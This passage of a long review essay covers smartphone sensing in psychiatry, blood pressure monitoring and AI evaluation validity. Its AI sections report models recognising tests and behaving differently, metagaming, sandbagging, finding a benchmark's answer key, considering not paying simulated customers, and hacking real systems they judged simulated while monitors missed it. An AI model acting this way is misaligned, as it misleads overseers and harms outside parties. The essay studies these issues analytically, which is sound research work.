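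In the larger sample of 5,262 users, the same procedure gave an AUC of 0.57 from two weeks of location tracking. Demographic details such as age and gender, which users can give in a minute, did slightly better, at 0.59. Combining these details with GPS data and step counts gave 0.60.

Müller and colleagues trained a new model on the large sample, which had nearly a hundred times as many people as the student sample, and it still did badly. So the poor result didn't come from applying a model trained on students to people who live differently.

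Predictions were still poor when Müller and colleagues trained separate models for similar people. Such models should have worked better if the problem was that the same movements can be normal for a retired man in the countryside and unusual for a student in a city. They trained one for every subgroup of at least 50 people, dividing them by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and urban or rural home, and by pairs of these. The average AUC was 0.52, and the best subgroup reached only 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved around didn't help either, nor did keeping only those with the most GPS data.

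That leaves at least two explanations for the students' 0.82. One is that students on the same campus share buildings, a timetable and holidays, so a student who stays in their room on a Tuesday morning stands out. Women aged 26 to 35 in American cities are demographically similar but have no comparable shared routine. The other is chance. If about half of the students had symptoms, sampling error would give the 0.82 a margin of roughly 0.11 either way, so chance could account for some of the gap but is unlikely to account for all of it.

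Small studies that happen to find strong effects are also easier to publish. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants and found signs of this bias. Fifteen of the 19 were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. Distance travelled had the strongest pooled correlation with depression, at −0.25, so people who travelled less tended to be more depressed. The correlations were −0.13 for location entropy and 0.10 for time at home.

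If the depressed and non-depressed groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.25 converts to an AUC of roughly 0.64, and one of 0.10 to roughly 0.56. Müller and colleagues' AUC of 0.57 is therefore close to what the pooled studies imply for most location measures, and the students' 0.82 is the outlier.

Despite these weak correlations, Terhorst and colleagues think location data could become a useful addition to other ways of diagnosing depression, and they cite two studies in which sensor data improved on self-ratings. Their pooled correlations compare people with one another. Only three of the studies tested whether a person's depression rises and falls with their own movements, and the results differed too much to combine. The relapse studies in schizophrenia rely on comparing each person with themselves over time, so the weak correlations here don't count directly against them.

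The best protection against results like the students' 0.82 is external validation, testing a finished model on people from a different sample, ideally at another site. According to figures cited in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026), only 2% of passive sensing studies do this, and the median sample is about 60 people. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used only smartphones and found a median of 52 people followed for eight weeks. Most published accuracy figures for sensing therefore come from studies about the size of Müller and colleagues' student sample, and nobody has checked whether they hold in other samples.

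### The missing comparison with clinicians

Insel complained about the impressions that clinicians form in short visits. The studies of patients and interns instead compared sensors with questions that people answered on their phones. Sensors could predict less well than those questions and still predict better than clinicians' impressions.

The clinician may not be hard to beat. Büscher and colleagues cite research in which clinicians' assessments of suicide risk failed to sort patients into clinically useful groups. A meta-analysis that Barrigon and colleagues cite found that 95% of patients classed as high-risk did not die by suicide, and that about half of all suicides were among patients classed as low-risk. (The false positives partly reflect how rare suicide is, but missing half of the deaths is a more serious failure.)

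When sensing research includes clinicians' ratings, researchers usually treat them as the correct answer. In Dumas and colleagues' review, 41 of the 65 studies checked their sensor data against validated clinical scales, some of which patients fill in themselves, and 9 used a clinician-confirmed diagnosis. Such a study can't show that sensors do better than the clinician, because any disagreement counts as the sensors' error. To find out which is better, researchers would need to record the clinician's and the sensors' forecasts on the same day, then compare both with a later outcome that depends on neither, such as admission to hospital.

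A Korean study, *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), comes closer than most to answering this question. Kim and colleagues collected two weeks of phone data from 95 adults in the general population. Clinicians rated each person on the Hamilton scales for depression and anxiety at the start and end. The researchers then tried to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same.

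For depression, a model using phone data, age, sex and the clinician's first rating reached an AUC of 0.74, or 0.72 when Kim and colleagues kept the test participants out of every stage of training. Without the first rating, the AUC dropped to 0.57 and the model was right 47% of the time, the same as predicting "no change" for everyone. For anxiety, removing the first rating lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.59 under the stricter procedure.

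This result is weak evidence that the clinician's rating predicts better than phone data. Of the 95 participants, 94 had no psychiatric diagnosis, and the average depression score was 2.5 on a scale where anything up to 7 counts as healthy. A score of zero can't fall, and an unusually high score tends to fall at the next measurement whatever happens to the person. The first rating would therefore help predict the direction of change even if the clinician had no insight into the person's future. Kim and colleagues also didn't test a model with the rating alone, so we can't tell how much the phone data added to it.

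### Why 24-hour blood pressure is a success

General medicine offers a much stronger precedent than psychiatry does so far. To record ambulatory blood pressure, a patient wears a cuff that inflates automatically throughout a day and night of ordinary life. *Interpretation of Ambulatory Blood Pressure Monitoring for Risk Stratification in Hypertensive Patients* (Angeli, Reboldi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence that these readings predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths better than readings taken in a doctor's office.

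The largest comparison they describe combined data on 7,030 people from Denmark, Belgium, Japan and Sweden. When the researchers put office and daytime out-of-office systolic pressure into one model along with other risk factors, the daytime reading remained a strong predictor of cardiovascular events, but the office reading was no longer statistically significant. In this test of incremental validity, the naturalistic record made the clinic measurement nearly redundant, which is close to the reverse of what happened with the interns.

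One reason is the white-coat effect, in which some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. They appear to have hypertension but have normal readings elsewhere. In a study of 4,406 people from Italy, the United States and Japan, those with white-coat hypertension had 1.15 times the stroke risk of people with normal blood pressure, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The risk was about double for people whose pressure was also high outside the clinic. But the office reading wasn't entirely misleading, because the white-coat group's risk increased over time and by about the ninth year had caught up with that of the other hypertensive group.

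The opposite error, missing high blood pressure, is more dangerous. People with masked hypertension have normal readings in the clinic but high ones in daily life, perhaps because of stress, smoking or alcohol. One study followed 4,939 treated patients for about three years. Among those with normal clinic readings, patients whose home readings were also normal had 11.1 cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year, compared with 30.6 for patients whose home readings were high.

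More office readings would not have solved this. Averaging reduces random error, but the white-coat effect raises office readings, so it stays in the average however many the doctor takes.

Blood pressure monitoring has advantages over psychiatric sensing. A cuff measures the same quantity in the clinic and in daily life, so only the setting changes. Replacing a psychiatric rating scale with a phone also changes the quantity, from symptoms such as hopelessness or hallucinations to distance travelled and screen time. High blood pressure also damages arteries directly, whereas staying at home is at most a sign of depression.

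The outcomes are also more objective, since whether someone has a stroke doesn't depend on how they respond to a questionnaire or where a researcher sets the threshold for "at least mild" symptoms. The samples are large enough to detect modest differences. The international comparison included 7,030 people, about 135 times the median sample in Dumas and colleagues' review.

Even so, not every feature of the 24-hour record is useful. Blood pressure normally falls at night, and people in whom it doesn't fall have more cardiovascular events. But in an analysis by Angeli's group, the size of this fall no longer predicted events once the researchers adjusted for kidney disease and thickening of the heart muscle. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better treatment. By 2023, no randomized trial had been designed to test whether treating masked hypertension prevents heart attacks and strokes.

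### Natural settings without passive collection

The blood pressure research also helps to separate the effect of measuring in a natural setting from the effect of collecting data passively, because some patients wear an automatic monitor while others actively take their own readings at home. Angeli and colleagues combined eight studies of masked hypertension. Compared with people with normal blood pressure, the risk of major cardiovascular disease was 2.00 times as high when automatic monitors had detected the condition and 2.13 times as high when patients' own readings had. Only two of the studies used patients' own readings, so the second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.35). Still, there is no sign that the readings had to be automatic, and taking them outside the clinic seems to have been enough.

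EMA is the closest psychiatric equivalent of a home blood pressure cuff. It measures much the same things a clinician asks about, such as mood, hopelessness and suicidal thoughts. In Czyz and colleagues' study, the EMA surveys and the wristband both collected data in a natural setting, but only the surveys predicted well. So if measuring psychiatric patients in daily life improves prediction, the evidence so far doesn't suggest that passive collection is the reason. We can't tell from the study how much the natural setting contributed, because nobody asked the same patients the same questions in a clinic.

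Reviews of other conditions found similar results. In *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment*, Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues (2026) combined seven of their own systematic reviews of depression and bipolar disorder, covering 111 studies and almost 20,000 people. Active measures generally agreed well with established scales. Passive measures agreed poorly in depression, and there was little evidence about them in bipolar disorder. Most of these results concern agreement, not forecasting. Astill Wright and colleagues don't think either type is ready to replace existing outcome measures.

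The drawback of active measures is that people have to keep answering. Across the studies in that synthesis, participants completed 64% of the assessments and 28% dropped out. About 4% said monitoring was burdensome or stressful, and about 2% said it worsened their mood. Missing answers can also make the forecast less accurate. Among the interns who answered the mood question on at least half of the days, the AUC for suicidal thoughts rose to 0.78 by the end of the quarter. Among those who answered less often, the AUC barely improved over time and didn't stay above 0.70.

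The best remaining argument for passive sensing is probably that a weak signal from a patient who has stopped answering questionnaires may be better than none. People with depression also told researchers that they would prefer a passive system. But passive systems lose people too. After six months, only 52% of the patients in Madrid still had phones uploading data.

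## Do AI models behave differently when they are tested?

An AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it, much as some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it (the white-coat effect). Researchers say a model shows "evaluation awareness" when it judges, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a test. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

Evaluation awareness distorts a test result only if the test differs detectably from real use, the model notices the difference while it works, and noticing it changes what the model does. There is strong evidence that models can tell most tests from real use, and good evidence that they sometimes do so unprompted. The evidence on how much this changes their behaviour is mixed.

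### Telling a test from real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this in three ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a finished transcript and classified it as real use or a test. This measures how well the model can distinguish the two when asked.

The other two measures use the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, to detect what it considers without being asked. One monitor looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or oversee the work. A model can metagame without concluding that it is in a test.

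Williams and colleagues applied the measures to real ChatGPT conversations, to replayed ones (where GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to the opening of a real conversation) and to a range of existing tests.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
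| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The scheming tests check whether a model will act covertly against the wishes of the people it works for, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it will cheat to get a good score.

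In every group of tests, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It misclassified some real conversations for a similar reason, largely ones in which users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

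These figures probably overstate how easy detection would be in some real work. Williams and colleagues drew their real conversations from ChatGPT and left out traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but several of the tests were coding tasks. The detector could therefore classify many transcripts correctly from their format alone. Format can't be the only problem with the comparison, though, because the detector was just as accurate on plain mathematics questions.

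In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones in a harder mix of 413 test and 333 real transcripts. Of the real ones, 145 came from agents, mostly doing coding work. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. This assumes models answer the question honestly, which nobody has tested.

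Li and colleagues also found that the models were partly responding to writing style. Every judge they compared rated real transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The effect remained when they replaced up to nine of the latest messages. This matters for replayed conversations because a new model normally continues a conversation that an older model began. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so the low rate of 5.12% doesn't show how a successor would classify them.

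### Voiced and unvoiced awareness

GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of scheming-test runs, nearly 1,500 times as often as in real conversations. But nearly all of those mentions came from one of the 15 scheming tests, which concerned sabotage of a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. Its subject may well have put the idea of an evaluation into the model's reasoning. The monitor found no such mentions in eight of the other tests.

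Metagaming was more widespread, appearing in 29% of SWE-Bench runs, where GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test. The model may have been reasoning about hidden checks on its code without considering why someone might run them.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces where such reasoning comes from. During one stretch of training for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training was aimed at capabilities and included no alignment exercises. Metagaming also increased in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise. OpenAI attributes it to reasoning about the grader being broadly useful for earning reward. If so, heavy training of capable models may tend to produce it.

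A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Evidence of this comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the rate of spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Tracking only these mentions would have wrongly suggested that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

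The trend isn't the same for every model. Anthropic reported in its system card (a report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes results from an Anthropic tool that translates this activity into text. The tool found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the coding test, and in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

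Showing that such a signal is right about a particular conversation is harder. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At the best layer of the network, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. But on individual prompts, its score barely matched what the models wrote, and for most of the models the match was no better than for a random direction in the network. Either the models recognised many tests without saying so, or the probe was detecting something other than recognition.

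Donnelly and colleagues wanted to observe when a model recognised a test, so they trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" sign in its answer whenever it did, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of interpretability methods could predict the sign from the model's earlier internal activity. None predicted it reliably, even though the model relied on obvious cues to recognise tests.

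The "§" sign is an imperfect label. The trained model produced it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 0.2% of runs in a test of whether agents misbehave at work. Before the training, the model's output had expressed suspicion of being evaluated in 13.5% of runs on the workplace test, so the sign probably missed some recognition in the kind of test that matters for safety. For now, a low rate of voiced awareness is weak evidence that a model mistook a test for real use, and internal measurements can't yet replace that rate.

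### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

Models often behave more safely in runs where they mention being tested, but this doesn't show that recognising a test makes them safer. An obviously harmful request may be both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse.

Williams and colleagues had monitors estimate how much metagaming influenced each decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations, mostly because metagaming rarely occurs in real conversations. The estimates also depend on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal what determined the decision. A stronger approach is to change a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

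In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, intervened in models' reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions became more common when Schoen's team suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and less common when they introduced it. The same project had trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

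*Value Leakage* (2026) used a simpler intervention on a different behaviour, the tendency of a model's own values to bias its answers. It added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behaviour. Models then mentioned evaluation more often and became much less biased. If they had already been silently treating the original prompts as tests, the sentence should have made little difference. However, such a sentence may also act as an instruction to be careful, so it could have a larger effect than when a model recognises a test on its own.

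*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments in which Anthropic dampened the model's internal signals associated with tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. These results don't necessarily conflict with studies that found larger effects, because the size of the effect could depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of intervention. But they do mean that a test isn't automatically worthless when a model recognises it.

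Anthropic has treated some tests as unusable when the model recognised them. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often mentioned that it was in an evaluation, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to reflect how it would act in real situations of that kind.

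### Recognition can also make behaviour worse

Recognising a test has so far mostly made models look safer than they otherwise would. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that it can also make them look less safe. In three open models, they identified internal patterns associated with reasoning about tests, then edited the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken those patterns. They then gave each model 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One task in each pair named a real university and the other an invented one.

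The table gives the share of tasks naming real universities that each model carried out.

| Model | Awareness weakened | Unedited | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.3% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

QwQ-32B and Distill-Qwen-32B complied more when their awareness of being tested was stronger, so a recognisable test could overstate their misconduct. Qwen3-32B instead complied twice as often when this awareness was weaker, so a recognisable test could understate its misconduct. The Qwen3 result is harder to interpret because compliance rose at least slightly whether the edit strengthened or weakened awareness, and a large edit might weaken a model's refusals regardless of its effect on awareness.

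A simpler comparison from the same experiment avoids this problem. Without any editing, all three models complied much more often when the university was fictional. QwQ-32B complied 69.7% of the time for fictional universities and 36.2% for real ones. A likely reason is that a forged transcript from "Test University" can't do much harm.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a similar excuse from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which considered not paying money it owed in a business simulation because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The article cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. If the model would have paid real customers, the simulation exaggerated its dishonesty. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with similar real decisions fits this pattern, as all six of their models did worse in the tests.

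A model can also fail a test because it recognises the test but misjudges what the tester wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that should refuse dangerous instructions but concludes that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, metagaming and misconduct both fell in one of OpenAI's tests and both rose in another. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The fall in metagaming is ambiguous, because o3 may have metagamed less or only written about it less.

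Capability scores can also be too low or too high. A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, or it may cheat, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, a test of web research. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model inferred from the style of the questions that it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and used the answer key. Doing so takes some skill at web research, but the score may overstate how well the model would answer ordinary users' questions, which have no answer key.

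### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure that covers errors in both directions. The evaluation differential (ED) is the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and how often it occurs in conditions like real use, when the tasks are the same:

ED = P(test) − P(real use)

For misconduct, a negative ED means the test underestimates the problem, and a positive ED means the test overestimates it. The definition doesn't require the model to be aware that it is being tested, so a difference counts whatever its cause.

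Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that the ED can't be calculated from an average score. Suppose one model misbehaves in every test and never in real use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. Both models score 50% when averaged over an equal mix of tests and real use, but the first has an ED of 100 percentage points and the second has an ED of zero. An ordinary benchmark is even less informative than this average because it contains no real-use conditions.

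The consequences depend on the claim that a developer wants to make. A claim that a model can do something survives, because one observed success proves it. A claim about how often a behaviour occurs in real use becomes weaker. The most vulnerable claims are that some behaviour stays below a safety limit. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is

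5% − (−20%) = 25%

and the claim is false even though the test seemed to support it. With an ED of +3 points, the real rate would be 2%. A test that is known to exaggerate misconduct can therefore still support a claim that the real rate is no higher than the measured one.

The ED is hard to measure because researchers have to present the same tasks in a convincing real-use form, and some tasks exist only as tests. It can't be calculated from Williams and colleagues' figures because their tests and their ChatGPT conversations contained different tasks. Schoen and colleagues' experiments come closer, but they still used scheming tests, even when they suppressed reasoning about tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied their framework only to published reports and didn't measure any new differentials, so their paper is most useful for showing which safety claims go beyond the evidence.

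### Mistaking the real world for a test

Most of this research concerns models that recognise a test as a test. Anthropic has disclosed the opposite error, in which models mistook real systems for part of a test, with more serious consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

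In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when the correct interpretation would have interfered with the task.

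Anthropic also reran the model from points within the incident, adding stronger signs that the situation was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After these experiments, the company attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

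In another incident, an internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack.

These incidents complicate the argument that misconduct in a simulation is less worrying because nobody gets hurt. That argument depends on a model being able to tell a simulation from reality and acting differently once it does. Mythos 5 did neither, at least until the evidence became overwhelming. A model that mistook real customers for simulated ones could therefore apply an excuse like Fable 5's to them.

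Anthropic found no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release. Those tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When the company built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

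Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that the exercises lacked. Even so, it cited the incidents in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A grader that reads production logs could make the same mistake, even in a natural setting.

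### Agents tested alone

Even when a model doesn't know it is being tested, a test can mislead by leaving out the other agents the model will work with. For example, a single copy of Claude worked alone in each of the security exercises that led to Anthropic's incidents. If an agent cheated in 1% of runs on its own, but in half of them after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it, testing it alone would understate how often it might cheat when working with others.

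The 1% would then be accurate for a lone agent but a poor forecast for a team. Making the test harder to recognise wouldn't help, and neither would using records of real work by agents who also worked alone. The tester would have to include the teammates in the test and know how often one of them cheats in the first place.

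## Do capability scores predict results in real use?

Testing an agent alone leaves out the people and other agents it would work with. Capability benchmarks usually give the model a complete description of a task and score the result automatically. In real use, somebody has to explain the task, judge the answer and decide what to do with it. So even when a model's high score is accurate, the model can help people less than they would expect from the score.

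### What a benchmark leaves out

The coding test SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass automated tests. This task differs from ordinary programming in several ways.

The benchmark contains only issues that someone has already solved, so it leaves out vague requests and jobs with no clear finish. The automatic scoring can also be wrong in either direction. OpenAI found that some tests in coding benchmarks reject valid solutions because a programmer wrote them to check one specific change. Conversely, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that passed by finding the later, corrected code in the project's history.

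The agent also works without a person to answer questions or ask for a second attempt, and it has a fixed budget of time, text and tools. These limits can make a score too low. In cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance kept rising as agents used more text, with each tenfold increase bringing roughly the same gain. Customers might therefore get better or worse results than the tester did, depending on how much text they let the agent use.

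Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read the step-by-step logs of benchmark runs instead of reporting only passes and failures. (These are records of tests, not production logs.) They tried this on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. One of its scores, pass^5, counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have a pass^5 of

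0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made pass^5 understate leading agents' abilities by nearly 50%. The logs also contained failures that would be serious in real use, but the score counted them the same as any other failure. For example, a coding agent fails a task whether it makes a typing error or deletes a whole branch of a project.

### Scores predict other scores

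Several researchers have directly tested how well benchmark scores predict other outcomes, but those outcomes were mostly scores on other tests. Benchmarks often predict these well. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in a large table of public scores, so a model's scores on a few benchmarks are often enough to estimate its scores on the rest.

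This raises a question about "economic" benchmarks such as GDPval, which imitate paid professional work. If they only measure general ability again, they tell a buyer little that older tests don't. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, examined this in August using a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. (A configuration is one model with a particular reasoning setting.)

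Zhu first used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the models' release dates explained about half of the variation in that factor. The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

Zhu then hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, using the 96 configurations with complete data. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one general factor did, which seems to contradict the structural result. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1, but did worse than the single factor with a different type of prediction model. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks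 better. So a single general score loses some information, but this doesn't appear to be specific to the economic benchmarks. Zhu didn't test whether a model with a high GDPval score is more useful to a business.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether benchmarks with better-written questions are better at predicting how models perform on other tasks. They gave 23 open models four commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or a false belief. The revised versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals, and they didn't predict performance on the other tasks any better. Removing bad questions may therefore not change which models score highest or why.

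They also tested incremental validity by checking whether commonsense scores improved a forecast based on a model's size and its results on unrelated tests. The scores consistently improved the forecast for only a few of the eight tasks. This result is limited because the models included Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are far behind current systems, and the smallest task had only 31 questions.

A benchmark might also contain useful information that is lost in the usual average. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two large models would give more helpful answers. The ordinary average across five benchmarks picked the right model 54% of the time, which is close to chance. When they gave more weight to the questions that had predicted helpfulness among smaller models, accuracy rose to 78%. But the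 helpfulness ratings came from a reward model (a model trained to imitate people's ratings), not from people using the models for their own purposes. With a different reward model, accuracy rose only from 48% to 62%. The weights clearly depend on the outcome they are meant to predict.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Studies of people using AI are less favourable to benchmarks. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 examples from medicine, education, law and software to illustrate a gap between scores and usefulness. One was a hospital algorithm that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in its developer's own validation. Because they gathered the examples for that purpose, the collection can't show how common the gap is, and randomised studies are better evidence.

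The clearest medical example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered University of Oxford study. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* explains that models such as GPT-4o get nearly perfect results on tests of medical knowledge, and that health authorities are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients.

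A later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public. Using ten medical scenarios, the study asked participants to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The three language models did well alone, but people using them chose the right kind of care no more often than a control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

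Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information in return. Participants also had trouble using the models' suggestions. A medical exam question avoids both of the participants' problems, because the examiner has already selected the relevant symptoms and the model's answer is the final one.

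Simulated conversations didn't predict these difficulties either. Perhaps a simulated patient describes symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

Medical training may not be enough for people to benefit from a capable model. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, Goh and colleagues found that those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

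Both studies used models that are now old, so they can't show how large the gap is today. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, which would help with missing information. Another limitation is that Bean and colleagues' participants made decisions about imaginary illnesses. But their study was a structured test with people in it, and it still revealed a problem that exam scores had missed.

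### Developers with and without AI

The most detailed field evidence comes from programming. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task in advance, then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

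The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning also predicted large reductions. Instead, AI increased the time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. Models with those scores could still slow the developers down, partly because the developers were already fast. They knew their projects well, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. A less experienced programmer on a new project might have benefited from the same models.

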